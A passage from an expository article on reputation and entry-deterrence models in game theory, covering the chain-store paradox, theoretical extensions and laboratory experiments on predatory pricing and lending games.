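In the row with two entrants left, 7.4 per cent of weak incumbents fight, which means 74 of them fight for every 100 automatic fighters. The last entrant, seeing a fight, therefore puts the chance of another at 100/174, or 0.57. Because *b* is spread evenly, the chance that this entrant stays out is also 0.57, which equals the amount an incumbent at the cut-off loses by fighting. With seven entrants left, even an incumbent that loses 1.5 by fighting will fight, although keeping out any one entrant is worth only 1.

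The only effect of incumbents that always acquiesce is to encourage an early test. If there is one of them for every ten weak incumbents in the example, the first entrant in a long queue faces a fight with probability 11/12 instead of 1, so there is a 1 in 12 chance that its *b* is high enough for it to enter. If that entrant meets a fight, everyone can rule out this kind of incumbent, and the following entrants stay out until fewer than seven are left. The cut-offs don't change. In Kreps and Wilson's example, no one entered until three entrants were left, but here a fight may also break out at the start, when a challenger checks whether the incumbent will resist at all.

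### The condition on patience

There is a limit to what an incumbent will pay for a reputation, even with an endless queue. Suppose that a single fight convinces every later entrant that the incumbent will always fight. From then on only the undeterrable entrants, a share γ of the total, come in. In each later market the incumbent gains 1 with probability 1 − γ and loses *c* with probability γ. Fighting now and always is worth

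−*c* + [β / (1 − β)] × [(1 − γ) − γ*c*],

and this is positive when

*c* < β(1 − γ) / (1 − β(1 − γ)).

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the inequality holds for at least the weak incumbent that loses least from a fight, since otherwise no weak incumbent would build a reputation. In their notation, the assumption is α(1) > −ρ(1 − β⁻¹(0)) / [1 − ρ(1 − β⁻¹(0))], where α(1) is that incumbent's negative payoff from a fight, ρ is the discount factor, and β⁻¹(0) is the share of entrants that cannot be deterred.

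Replacing *c* with 1/*a* turns the condition into β(1 − γ) > 1/(1 + *a*). This is the threshold from Kreps and Wilson's model with the discount factor multiplied by the share of entrants who can be deterred, so undeterrable entrants have the same effect as impatience. With β at 0.9 and no undeterrable entrants, an incumbent would pay up to nine times the gain from one deterred entry to establish its reputation. If one entrant in ten is undeterrable, the maximum falls to 4.3 times, and if half are, to 0.8. In the last case, the incumbent would not fight if a fight cost as much as it gains from deterring one entry, even if it faced an endless series of entrants.

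### What raises the value of a reputation

Milgrom and Roberts prove that any weak incumbent willing to fight with a given number of entrants left would also fight with more left. As the number left grows, the cut-off cost approaches the limit in the inequality above. If every weak incumbent's cost is below that limit, they all fight when enough entrants are left. Any incumbent whose cost is above it acquiesces however many entrants are coming. Only the number still to come matters, so an incumbent with six entrants left behaves the same whether it started with ten or a thousand.

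The limit doesn't depend on ε. If entrants are less suspicious, the queue has to be longer before weak incumbents are willing to fight, but the same incumbents fight once it is long enough.

Greater patience also raises the cut-off. An incumbent that cares more about later profits gains more from deterrence, so incumbents that lose more by fighting become willing to fight. Entrants then have more reason to stay out, which makes fighting one stage earlier even more valuable. Milgrom and Roberts show that smaller losses from fighting, better outside opportunities for entrants and a stronger suspicion that the incumbent fights automatically also raise the cut-off.

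The more often the incumbent can use a reputation, therefore, the more it is worth and the larger the losses worth accepting to build it. Milgrom and Roberts expected this to hold well beyond price wars, and suggested that people who move often have less reason to build a reputation for honest dealing.

But a reputation is useful only with entrants who know how the incumbent responded to earlier ones, and in this model they all do. Khachatryan and Lukyanov (2025) relaxed that assumption in a game with two markets and two periods, where entrants in one market only sometimes see what the incumbent did in the other. An incumbent with a strong initial reputation fights a lone early entrant. One with a weak reputation does so only some of the time, and acquiesces if entrants come into both markets together.

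### When everyone knows but nobody is sure of the others

So far, the entrants have been unsure whether the incumbent is weak. Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that reputation can survive even if every entrant knows that the incumbent is weak but isn't certain that the others know. This happened in the earlier example with three states of the world, where a weak incumbent would fight because there was an even chance that the second entrant was still in doubt.

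With more entrants waiting, a much smaller chance is enough. Suppose that, with Selten's payoffs (*a* = 1.5), one entrant has come in and ten more are waiting. All ten know that the incumbent is weak, but the incumbent thinks there is a one in ten chance that they don't, in which case a fight would keep them all out. Fighting costs 1 and has an expected gain of 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, so the incumbent fights. It risks only that one fight, because it can give up if the next entrant comes in anyway. Wilson notes that such a fight could happen even though both sides lose by it and the entrant under attack knows that it won't deter the next one.

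The doubt can be even more indirect. An incumbent that knows every entrant knows it is weak may fight early entrants so that later ones think it is unsure whether they all know. The later entrants then have to allow for the possibility that it might fight to impress people it believes are in doubt.

Small doubts of this kind are enough because Selten's proof needs common knowledge, which private knowledge can't supply. If each rival separately obtains the incumbent's accounts and sees that the incumbent can't afford a price war, each still doesn't know what the others have seen or what the incumbent thinks they have seen. According to Wilson, an announcement in front of all the players could create common knowledge, because each would see the others hearing it. An incumbent's bluff may therefore keep working after every rival has privately learned the truth, but fail once the truth is announced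 publicly.

### Why fights are rare

Return to the numerical example, but with only two entrants, and let the suspicion that the incumbent is an automatic fighter shrink towards zero.

| Automatic fighters per 1,000 weak incumbents | Weak incumbents that would fight the first entrant | Chance that a fight keeps the second entrant out | Chance of a fight in the first market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4% | 57% | 13% |
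| 10 | 1.0% | 51% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |

In the example, fights become very rare, but one that does happen still keeps the second entrant out half the time. Milgrom and Roberts show that this probability approaches the lowest possible cost of fighting divided by the discount factor, or 1 if that ratio is greater than 1. The ratio in the example is 0.5.

The chance can't fall below that level. If it did, even the weak incumbent with the lowest cost of fighting would lose by fighting, so only automatic fighters would fight. Any fight would then prove that the incumbent was an automatic fighter, and the second entrant would certainly stay out. Instead, just enough weak incumbents fight to keep the expected gain from deterrence equal to the lowest cost of fighting. Their number has to stay in proportion to the number of automatic fighters, so as automatic fighters become rare, weak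 incumbents that fight do too. In the limit the incumbent behaves exactly as in Selten's proof, but the second entrant does not, because a fight could still deter it.

Kreps and Wilson's theory is hard to test on a long queue because the entrants stay out. It is no easier to test on a short queue when the entrants' suspicion is tiny, because almost every entrant comes in and almost every incumbent acquiesces, as Selten's proof predicts. The two theories differ over what an entrant would do after a fight, and there are hardly any fights to observe. Milgrom and Roberts remark that "predation will only rarely need to be practiced". So a historian who finds no price wars has not refuted the theory, whether many firms entered the market or none did.

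If every entrant can be deterred, even an incumbent that always fights will fight only a few times. As in Kreps and Wilson's model, each fight multiplies the entrants' suspicion by at least 1/*b*. Milgrom and Roberts calculate that if no entrant has a *b* above 0.25 and ε is one in a thousand, at most four entrants would ever come in, whether the queue held ten or ten thousand. The maximum is nine if ε is one in a million, and fourteen if it is one in a billion.

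Under the theory, a weak incumbent that has acquiesced once should never fight again, and every later entrant should come in. A fight should also make the next entrant less likely to enter, if the two entrants have similar prospects. An industry in which the incumbent gave way to one rival and then fought the next would contradict the theory, if the markets were alike and the entrants knew what had happened.

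Researchers can seldom establish those conditions from company records. Wilson points out that a study of a real industry tests many assumptions at once, so when a prediction fails, it is rarely clear which assumption was wrong. He considers experiments more promising, because a simple design can yield definite predictions about a few measurable things.

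## When a reputation for fighting fails in theory

Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could obtain almost any result by cleverly choosing the entrants' initial doubt. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) found a result that holds for most such choices. Entrants may suspect the incumbent of following any number of fixed policies, from fighting everyone to accepting everyone. As long as one of these is the policy the incumbent would most like to commit to, a patient enough incumbent earns nearly the Stackelberg payoff, which is what it would earn by making that commitment. In the entry game, the best policy is to fight every entry, which would keep all deterrable entrants out and earn the incumbent *a* in each of their markets.

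The result holds in every Nash equilibrium. In the endless game where entrants have no doubts about the incumbent's type, the players could settle on "never fight, always enter", and the incumbent could not change that outcome. If the entrants even slightly suspect that the incumbent is committed to fighting, a patient incumbent can avoid it by fighting until they stop entering.

### A limit on surprises

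The proof doesn't require anyone to work out the equilibrium. Wolitzky gives it in a few lines, and it is simplest with the payoffs used so far. Let the incumbent fight every time. As in Kreps and Wilson's game, each fight multiplies the belief that the incumbent always fights by at least 1/*b*, so after *K* fights the belief is at least *q*/*b*ᴷ. Since it can't exceed 1,

*K* ≤ ln *q* / ln *b*.

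With *q* = 0.001 and *b* = 1/2, the right-hand side is 9.97, so at most nine entrants ever come in.

In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a doubt of this size also left nine markets exposed, but they were always the last nine. In an endless game the nine surprises can come at any time, and they hurt the incumbent most if they come first. It then loses 1 in each of the first *K* markets and earns *a* in all later ones, which gives a discounted average per market of

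β*ᴷa* − (1 − β*ᴷ*).

With *a* = 2 and *K* = 9, this is 1.74 if β is 0.99, but only 0.16 if β is 0.9. If β is below about 0.885, it is negative, and the guarantee is worthless because the incumbent could get 0 by always acquiescing.

Wolitzky points out that the entrants only have to expect a fight. They don't have to believe that the incumbent fights automatically, and they may well think it is fighting to protect its reputation.

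*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that a "patient" incumbent here is one that expects, with high probability, to play arbitrarily many rounds. The argument also relies on entrants that have no reputation of their own to defend, arrive one at a time, and see clearly what happened to earlier entrants.

### Challengers with something to prove

Kreps and Wilson also studied a game with a single entrant that can enter repeatedly. The incumbent doesn't know whether fighting can deter this entrant, and with probability γ it can't. A deterrable entrant can now bluff too, by returning after each fight as if it were undeterrable.

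They found the exact solution for separate rounds "extraordinarily tedious" and worked out a version in which time runs continuously. Suppose *t* units of time are left. If the entrant gives in, the incumbent has the market to itself and collects *at* over the remaining time. If the incumbent gives in, the entrant collects *bt*. While both hold out, a weak incumbent loses 1 per unit of time and a deterrable entrant loses 1 − *b*.

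Neither side can plan to give in at a definite moment, because the other would hold out until just after it, so both randomise. A weak incumbent is willing to continue only if its loss of 1 per unit of time equals the entrant's chance of giving in per unit of time multiplied by *at*, where *t* is the time left. With *a* = 2 and ten units left, that chance must be 5 per cent. By the same reasoning, with *b* = 1/2, the incumbent's chance of giving in must be 10 per cent. The longer the fight lasts, the more each side believes that the other isn't bluffing.

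Once the war has begun, a weak incumbent and a deterrable entrant each get 0 on average, since either could get 0 by giving in at once. In a long war, both can end up with less than 0. With these payoffs and ten units of time at the start, an entrant that wins after more than five units has already lost more than it will gain, as has an incumbent that wins after more than about 6.7 units.

What a weak incumbent can expect at the outset depends on which side has the stronger reputation. The two are evenly matched when

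γ = *q*^(*b*/((1 − *b*)*a*)).

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1/2, this is the square root of *q*. If γ is lower, a deterrable entrant gives in immediately with some probability. If γ is higher, a weak incumbent does. With *q* = 0.1 and ten units of time, Kreps and Wilson's formulas give these expected payoffs:

| Chance that the entrant is undeterrable (γ) | Weak incumbent | Deterrable entrant |
|---|---|---|
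| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 13.7 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 0.316 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

Doubt about the entrant first reduces the value of the incumbent's reputation and then eliminates it. A larger *a* delays this. If *a* were 4 instead of 2, a weak incumbent would still expect to gain something until γ reached 0.56. In the game with doubt only about the incumbent, *a* didn't affect how many entrants were certain to stay out. With doubt about both sides, *a* helps determine who gives in first, because the side with more to gain from winning can hold out longer.

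This kind of war requires a challenger that expects to play again. Kreps and Wilson also considered a series of entrants that each play only once and all have the same payoffs, which the incumbent doesn't know. The first entrant nearly always reveals those payoffs by staying out if it is deterrable, because it would bear the loss from a bluff and later entrants would get the benefit. A weak incumbent still has a substantial chance of fighting the first few entries, to discourage deterrable entrants from entering, but no long war follows. Atakan and Ekmekci (2008) studied two equally patient players who may each have a commitment, and found that play again approaches a war of attrition.

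In the entry game, the guarantee still holds against a long-lived challenger, even a quite patient one, if the entrant's payoffs are certain and the incumbent is much more patient than the entrant. In many other games, as Wolitzky describes, the opponent may fear that the incumbent will be tough until the opponent gives way and then punish it anyway, which leaves it no reason to give way. An entrant that stays out has no reason for this fear, because it gets 0 whatever the incumbent does.

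### Several challengers at once

An incumbent's fighting can deter only entrants who have yet to decide. In *Reputation and Simultaneous Opponents*, Fudenberg and Kreps study opponents who arrive at the same time. In the earlier example with ten entrants, *a* = 2, *b* = 1/2 and *q* = 0.1, a weak incumbent could expect a payoff of 14 when the entrants came one after another. If all ten have to decide at the same moment, a weak incumbent has no later entrants to impress, so it acquiesces to everyone. All ten enter, because the chance of meeting a strong incumbent is only 0.1, and a weak incumbent gets 0.

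Suppose the entrants come in groups, and each group sees what happened to the one before. A strong incumbent fights every member of a group, so a weak one must do the same or reveal that it is weak. Larger groups increase both the loss from bluffing and the gain, but they leave fewer chances for the entrants to become more convinced that the incumbent is strong. If the ten entrants come in five pairs, the first two pairs stay out and a weak incumbent expects a payoff of 8. If they come in two groups of five, it expects 0, the same as if they had all come at once. Having many entrants makes a reputation valuable only if most of them can see how the incumbent treated earlier ones before deciding whether to enter.

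Real contests often last long enough for one challenger to see how another is faring and withdraw, which restores some of the incumbent's reason to fight. But the incumbent may still give way when several challengers enter at once, as incumbents with weak reputations did in Khachatryan and Lukyanov's game.

Attackers who act at the same time can also escape blame because the defender may suspect one of the others. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) modelled this in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, with cyberattacks in mind. Several attackers may strike a defender, who sees only an unreliable sign of who did it and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more, which gives the others a reason to become more aggressive too. Even a defender known to be tough may then fail to deter any of them, because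 each expects another attacker to be blamed.

### Fights that others see unclearly

Later entrants may know only from rumours what happened to earlier ones, and some of the rumours will be wrong, but this alone doesn't destroy the guarantee. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) explain in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that a patient incumbent can still convince its opponents, provided that no other behaviour would produce the same pattern of reports. Whenever the incumbent fights after entrants thought a fight unlikely, the reports will typically raise their belief that it always fights, so they can't go on thinking a fight unlikely for many rounds.

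But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when opponents observe play imperfectly, no player can indefinitely keep a reputation for behaviour that wouldn't be credible if the opponents knew what kind of player they faced. A weak incumbent's willingness to fight is such behaviour, so its reputation for fighting won't last under these conditions.

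Suppose that one report in ten is wrong, and that entrants see a 99 per cent chance that the incumbent always fights and a 1 per cent chance that it always acquiesces. An entrant that can't be deterred comes in, and the incumbent acquiesces. If this is reported correctly, the odds that the incumbent always fights fall from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1, because a report of acquiescence is nine times as likely if it always acquiesces as if it always fights. Entrants are still 92 per cent sure that it always fights, so those that can be deterred stay away. The incumbent has avoided a fight with little damage to its reputation. It will be tempted to do the same whenever its record is good enough, and over time these lapses will reveal that it doesn't always fight. If entrants could see its actions without error, a single lapse would reveal this.

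This is a small loss for the incumbent at the start of the game. With β at 0.99, the markets after the first 300 make up only 5 per cent of the series' value. The loss is more serious for people who assume that a reputation earned long ago still protects them.

Wolitzky describes two ways theorists have explained reputations that do last. In one, a new incumbent has a small chance of taking over in every round, and entrants are as unsure about the newcomer as they initially were about the first incumbent. They can therefore never be certain for long that they face a weak incumbent. If the chance of a takeover is ρ, the incumbent always has the same guarantee as at the start of a game with an initial doubt of ρ*q*. With ρ = 0.01 and *q* = 0.001, the limit on surprises rises from nine to sixteen.

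The other explanation is that the opponents have short memories. In one model, customers decide how far to trust a seller. The seller behaves well until its record looks clean, cheats as much as it can, and then starts again, so its reputation comes and goes in an endless cycle.

The guarantee may hold even if entrants see none of the incumbent's past actions. In Harry Pei's *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), each opponent sees what its predecessors decided and gets a private hint about what the long-lived player is doing now. The guarantee holds if the hints are "unboundedly informative", meaning that an opponent occasionally gets a hint that leaves practically no doubt.

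### Reasons that nobody else can see

Entrants may see every fight and still not know what provoked it. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) studies this problem, starting from Thomas Schelling's point that a threat to shoot anyone who takes one more step works only if people believe they are safe when they stop. An incumbent that fights often may have a reputation for fighting attackers, or for fighting whether or not it is attacked.

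In their example, each challenger either attacks or holds back. The incumbent gets a private report, correct with probability *p*, of what the challenger did. It then fights or acquiesces. Later challengers see whether it fought but not what the report said. The incumbent's payoffs are:

| | Report of no attack | Report of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent acquiesces | 1 | *y* |
| Incumbent fights | *x* | 0 |

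Both *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 1, so fighting always lowers the incumbent's payoff, by *y* after a report of an attack and by 1 − *x* after a report of none. Suppose challengers see from the record that the incumbent fights half the time. It may be fighting only when the report points to an attack, which gives challengers a reason to hold back. Or it may be fighting at random, in which case they might as well attack. Since the record fits both, challengers have to work out which an ordinary incumbent would prefer. It would prefer the one that lowers its payoff less for the same number of fights.

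If *x* + *y* is below 1, fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff less after a report of an attack than after a report that the challenger held back. With *p* = 0.9, *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.2, the loss is 0.2 after a report of an attack and 0.5 otherwise. Challengers can infer that the incumbent reserves fighting for attackers, and a patient incumbent is guaranteed a payoff of at least nearly 0.9, as much as it would get by committing itself. If *x* rises to 0.9, fighting a challenger that seems to have held back lowers the payoff by only 0.1, so the incumbent would rather fight those challengers than apparent attackers. Challengers then gain nothing by holding back. If they also think it unlikely that the incumbent has committed itself to fighting only attackers, its payoff falls to about 0.28, the same as if it never fought and every challenger attacked.

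Unless others can see why it fights, an incumbent that finds it easier to fight harmless challengers than dangerous ones can't gain a reputation for deterrence, however patient it is and however often it fights. Even when fighting attackers is easier, entrants may suspect that the incumbent is committed to fighting just as often but at random. Luo and Wolitzky's guarantee then holds only if entrants think this is much less likely than a commitment to fight only attackers.

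An entrant may learn more from a fight than how likely another one is. Wolitzky discusses a model of Pei's in which customers go to a restaurant only if the cook is both talented and hard-working. If the cook works hard every night, customers come to believe that the hard work will continue, but not that the food will be good. In general the guarantee fails in such cases, but it holds if the opponent has only two options and the tougher or better action is also a sign of the better type. An incumbent in the entry game has reason to worry about this if outsiders can infer from a fierce price war how profitable the market must be.

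### A commitment that the incumbent chose

Milgrom and Roberts's automatic fighter may have bound itself in advance, for example by signing contracts that reward its managers for fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) asked in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* whether a rational incumbent would want to bind itself like this. In their model, there is a small probability that the incumbent can bind itself to a complete plan for all the markets. Entrants see the plan but have a small chance of misunderstanding it. As in Selten's result, every entrant comes in and the incumbent never fights.

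Entrants can work out which plan a bound incumbent would choose in equilibrium. They attribute any other plan to a misunderstanding, so the incumbent can't influence them by choosing differently. In the last market where the plan includes a fight, the fight is useful only if it keeps out that market's entrant, because everyone after that will enter anyway. An unbound incumbent has copied the plan up to this point, so the entrant can't tell from the record whether the incumbent is bound. An unbound incumbent also has no later market to protect, so it will acquiesce. The entrant still thinks a bound incumbent is unlikely, and enters. A bound incumbent would therefore do better to drop this fight from its plan. The same reasoning then applies to the fight before it, and so on back to the first.

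The argument requires the misunderstandings to happen, but only rarely. With *q* = 0.1 and *b* = 1/2, the proof covers any error rate above zero and below 10 per cent. Adolph and Wolfstetter admit that they ruled out plans with a random element, and that allowing them might bring back an equilibrium in which commitment has some value.

Their result rules out a reputation that rests only on a commitment the incumbent would have chosen for itself, but not one that rests on something the incumbent didn't choose. If a bound incumbent had to fight everyone, the game would be the same as Kreps and Wilson's, and entrants would stay out as before. An incumbent may therefore be better protected if entrants think its owner enjoys fighting than if it has a carefully drafted contract.

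### Driving away the wrong people

In all these games the incumbent wants everyone to stay out, but often an incumbent wants some people to come in, and then concern for its reputation can do harm. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows this with the example of a car mechanic. Only the mechanic can tell whether a car needs a cheap tune-up or a new engine, and some mechanics replace the engine every time. An honest mechanic who replaces a broken engine risks looking like one of them, and so is tempted to do a tune-up instead. Motorists realise this and stop coming, so the whole value of the trade is lost even though the mechanic wants to do the right repair.

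Something similar could happen to the owner of a shopping centre who wants to keep out dishonest traders and let space to honest ones. An owner who is afraid of looking soft may evict tenants on weak evidence. This will give the owner a reputation for toughness, but honest traders will then rent elsewhere, leaving the building empty.

Levine and Fudenberg warned that their result needs adjusting when one player moves after the other, because different strategies can then look the same. This does little harm in the entry game, because if everyone stays out, the incumbent earns *a* in every market even though nobody learns whether it would have fought. A mechanic without customers also can't show what they would have done, but they earn nothing. Luo and Wolitzky note that adding mechanics who are committed to behaving well doesn't solve the problem, because motorists who stay away can't see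 what the mechanic does.

Ely and Välimäki found that these losses can be avoided if the motorists also have long-run objectives. Shortening their memories helps less. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, if motorists remember a long but limited stretch of recent periods, one bad sign keeps some of them away, their absence keeps others away, and the market still collapses. If their memory is very short, the market survives, but only because they never learn enough to change their decisions. No memory length in between lets them learn something useful without tempting the mechanic to do the wrong repair.

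## What people do when they play the game in the laboratory

Wilson preferred experiments to industry records because a researcher who designs the game knows the payoffs, the number of entrants and what each entrant has seen. The researcher can also decide how many incumbents are strong, by paying some subjects more for fighting than for acquiescing. Since the 1980s, economists and political scientists have had paid volunteers, mostly students, play Selten's game and close variants of it. Many weak incumbents in these experiments fight early entrants and give way at the end, as Kreps and Wilson's model predicts. But they don't fight at the predicted rates, and changing the payoffs or the number of entrants often doesn't have the effect the model predicts.

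### Fighting with and without planted strong incumbents

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had a single incumbent face a series of different entrants over eight periods. They planted strong incumbents in some sessions, while in others every incumbent was weak. Weak incumbents fought often in the early periods of both kinds of session.

When the experimenters plant no strong incumbents, the game is Selten's with eight towns instead of twenty, so his proof predicts no fights. Kreps and Wilson's model can explain fights, because entrants may suspect that some subjects enjoy fighting whatever the experimenter pays them. But Jung and colleagues rejected several of that model's predictions and found behavior that departed in important ways from more general sequential equilibrium models.

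Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, tested whether people fight simply because they dislike being challenged. They used the payoffs from the 1994 experiment, in which a weak incumbent earned 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 if it acquiesced to entry and 70 if it fought. An incumbent lost 90 points by fighting and gained 140 by deterring an entrant, so *a* was 140/90, or about 1.56, close to Selten's 1.5. When weak incumbents faced only one entrant, they chose to fight in just 8 per cent of cases. They fought far more often when other entrants were waiting, so most of those who fought then were doing it to deter those entrants.

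James Sundali's 1995 doctoral dissertation, *An experimental investigation of market entry problems*, describes three experiments on Selten's game. They differed in the payoffs, the number of entrants, the anonymity of the chain store and whether subjects played one role or both. Some chain stores tried to deter entry, but competitors still entered in 459 of 550 trials, or 83 per cent. Sundali thought deterrence might succeed with higher payoffs or more entrants.

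### Four entrants or eight

Tingley and Walter tested the effect of the number of entrants. They are political scientists interested in whether governments gain by looking tough, but they told their subjects nothing about governments or markets and called the players "first movers" and "second movers". Some Princeton subjects played with four entrants per incumbent and others with eight. Everyone knew the number of entrants and that each incumbent had a one in three chance of being strong. Each entrant saw how the incumbent had treated earlier ones. Subjects played the whole series four times in the same role, but an incumbent could be weak in one series and strong in the next.

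Tingley and Walter compared their subjects' behaviour with the sequential equilibrium:

| | Four entrants: predicted | Four entrants: observed | Eight entrants: predicted | Eight entrants: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entrant | 36% enter | over 80% enter | none enter | most enter |
| Weak incumbent's reply to the first entrant | sometimes fights | most acquiesce | always fights | most acquiesce |
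| Later entrants, if the incumbent has never acquiesced | 36% enter | entry falls, but stays above 36% | none enter in the next two markets, then 36% | entry falls, eventually to near 36% |
| Weak incumbent in the second-last market | more likely to acquiesce than before | usually still fights | more likely to acquiesce than before | usually still fights |

The predicted 36 per cent comes from the rule that an undecided entrant must stay out with probability 1/*a*. Here that is 90/140, or 64 per cent.

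Weak incumbents fought too little at the start and too much near the end. Milgrom and Roberts had proved that an incumbent should be more willing to fight when more entrants are still to come, but in the experiment, weak incumbents with eight entrants were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first one than those with four.

The readiness to fight in the shorter game may still have been sensible. An incumbent loses 90 points by fighting and recovers them if the fight deters, on average, 0.64 later entrants. The four-entrant game has three entrants after the first. In both versions of the game, weak incumbents who fought the first entrant earned less in that market but more in the later ones. Some of this difference may reflect how the same people handled later entrants, because the early fights were not assigned at random. But entrants did respond to an incumbent's record, and were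 significantly more likely to challenge one that had backed down.

The incumbents who acquiesced to the first entrant, with seven still to come, are harder to defend. They learned slowly, and after four repetitions weak incumbents in the eight-entrant game still acquiesced to the first entrant about half the time. In a questionnaire afterwards, one subject advised future players to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time". Another said it took a while to realize that fighting the first entrant could earn 300 points later.

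Subjects differed widely around the average. Many either fought regularly or backed down regularly, and nearly half never tried to build a reputation. Milgrom and Roberts's model allows for incumbents that always acquiesce, which gives early entrants a reason to test the incumbent. Suppose that half of the weak incumbents always acquiesce and the other half fight. If one incumbent in three is strong, the first entrant faces a fight with probability 2/3. If the incumbent does fight, later entrants have much more reason to stay away. This would produce roughly the pattern in the experiment, where entry was very high at first and levelled off from the third entrant onwards.

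Tingley and Walter suggest that entrants anticipated this variety among incumbents. They also consider a simpler motive, resentment of the unequal payoffs. An entrant that stayed out earned 95 points while the incumbent collected 300, and entering narrowed the gap whatever the incumbent did. Some entrants complained afterwards that the game favoured incumbents. Entry rates hardly changed over the four repetitions, which fits resentment at least as well as careful forecasting.

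The fights near the end may have been less of a mistake than they look. A weak incumbent that has never acquiesced loses 90 points by fighting in the second-last market. If the last entrant then stays out with the predicted probability of 64 per cent, the incumbent's expected gain is 0.64 × 140, or about 90 points. It roughly breaks even, so experience gives it no reason to stop. In the 1994 experiment too, half of the inexperienced weak incumbents that had never acquiesced fought in the second-last period.

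Incumbents had to choose a reply before learning whether the entrant had come in, as in Trockel's version of the game. But Tingley and Walter found virtually no difference when they ran a single-entrant version both ways, so the order of moves probably doesn't explain much of the fighting.

### The homemade prior

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had earlier studied a lending game and found that borrowers kept up their reputations late in the game more than the theory predicts. A borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender decides whether to lend, and a borrower who receives a loan decides whether to repay it. Most borrowers earn more from a single loan by defaulting, but there is a small, known probability that the borrower is honest, meaning that its payoffs favour repayment. An ordinary borrower can repay early loans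 to make later lenders think it is honest, much as a weak incumbent fights early entrants to look strong. Near the end, it has less to gain from its reputation and should default more often.

After many repetitions of the eight-loan series, play roughly matched the equilibrium, but borrowers repaid for longer, and more often, than it predicted. Lenders had been told how likely a borrower was to have payoffs that rewarded honesty. To explain the extra repayment, Camerer and Weigelt supposed that lenders also suspected other borrowers would repay anyway, out of decency or habit. They called this extra suspicion a "homemade" prior. A value of 0.17, added to the announced probability, made the borrowers' behaviour rational.

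In the earlier example with ten entrants, *b* = 1/2 and *q* = 0.1, adding a homemade prior of 0.17 raises the entrants' belief that the incumbent is strong to 0.27, which is enough to deter the second-last entrant. Only the last market is then exposed, instead of the last three, and a weak incumbent fights for certain until two entrants are left. If the experimenter plants no strong incumbents, the homemade prior of 0.17 is still enough to keep out the first eight entrants.

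This could explain why weak incumbents fight even when the experimenter has included no strong ones. The suspicion also has some basis, since weak incumbents chose to fight 8 per cent of the time in the single-entrant game. That is about half of 0.17, though it comes from a different game and measures what people did rather than what others expected them to do.

However, researchers infer the homemade prior from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If subjects bring such a belief to the experiment, similar subjects should bring a similar belief to the next one. Neral and Ochs (1992) ran the lending game again in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* and got much the same results with the original payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. No homemade prior of the kind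 Camerer and Weigelt proposed could account for this change.

Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, tested several modified models on data from earlier experiments. In one, players believe that any move might be an accident, so a borrower with a good record who misses one payment doesn't lose all credit. Some of these models fitted well, but the size of the correction they needed varied between experimental designs. Because the correction has to be estimated again for every experiment, the models are of little use for predicting what a new group of challengers will do.

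A homemade belief in strong incumbents also can't explain why so many of Tingley and Walter's first entrants came in. That belief should have made entrants more cautious and weak incumbents more willing to fight. Camerer and Weigelt argued that risk-averse entrants would enter less and that weak incumbents would then back down less. This might explain the late fights, but it makes the early entry harder to understand. The subjects seem to have had homemade beliefs about soft incumbents as well as tough ones.

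### When the payoffs change

The theory makes counterintuitive predictions about the effect of payoffs. Suppose deterring an entrant becomes worth more to the incumbent, so that *a* rises from 2 to 4. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a weak incumbent's odds of fighting stay the same, while undecided entrants stay out less often, with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. One might expect weak incumbents to fight more and entrants to be more careful. Lenders in the lending game should adjust their odds as undecided entrants do, although neither group gains anything by doing so.

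Duman (2020), in *Does Informational Equivalence Preserve Strategic Behavior?*, tested Trockel's version of the chain-store game with 96 incumbents and 480 entrants at two Turkish universities. If the entrant stayed out, an incumbent that had chosen to fight earned 5 lira in one treatment, as in Selten's figures, and 10 lira in the other. Incumbents chose to fight more often when deterrence was worth 10 lira, but entry did not fall significantly. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the entrants would respond to the higher payoff and the incumbents would not. That equilibrium doesn't strictly apply, because the game has no strong incumbents, but the result suggests that people respond much more readily to their own payoffs than to someone else's.

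Entrants responded to past behaviour. The odds of entry were about 60 per cent lower if the incumbent had fought in the previous round than if it hadn't. With deterrence worth 5 lira, incumbents earned 46.86 lira on average, only a little more than the 40 they would have got by sharing every market. Forty per cent of entrants came in at every opportunity.

### Limited foresight as a rival explanation

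Subjects might also fight early and surrender late because nobody looks far enough ahead. *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games* (Ho and Su, 2010) assumes that each player follows a rule of some level *k*, which is the best reply to the rule one level below. A level-*k* rule gives the same moves as backward induction in any game with *k* or fewer stages. A player who reasons three steps ahead can see the end of a short game but not of a long one. An incumbent can therefore gain by fighting until its opponents can see the end, even if everyone knows that it is weak. This is close to Selten's account of the chain-store manager.

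In Ho and Su's model, players learn from experience how far others reason, and their play moves towards backward induction. In Tingley and Walter's experiment, weak incumbents instead fought early entrants more as they gained experience. This doesn't clearly refute the model, because one incumbent in three was strong and early fighting was part of the equilibrium. But the fights are hard to dismiss as beginners' errors when they became more common with practice. Ho and Su showed that their model can produce fighting in the chain-store game, but they fitted it only to data from the centipede game. In that game, two players take turns either to take most of a growing pot of money, which ends the game, or to pass it to the other.

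### Markets with real prices

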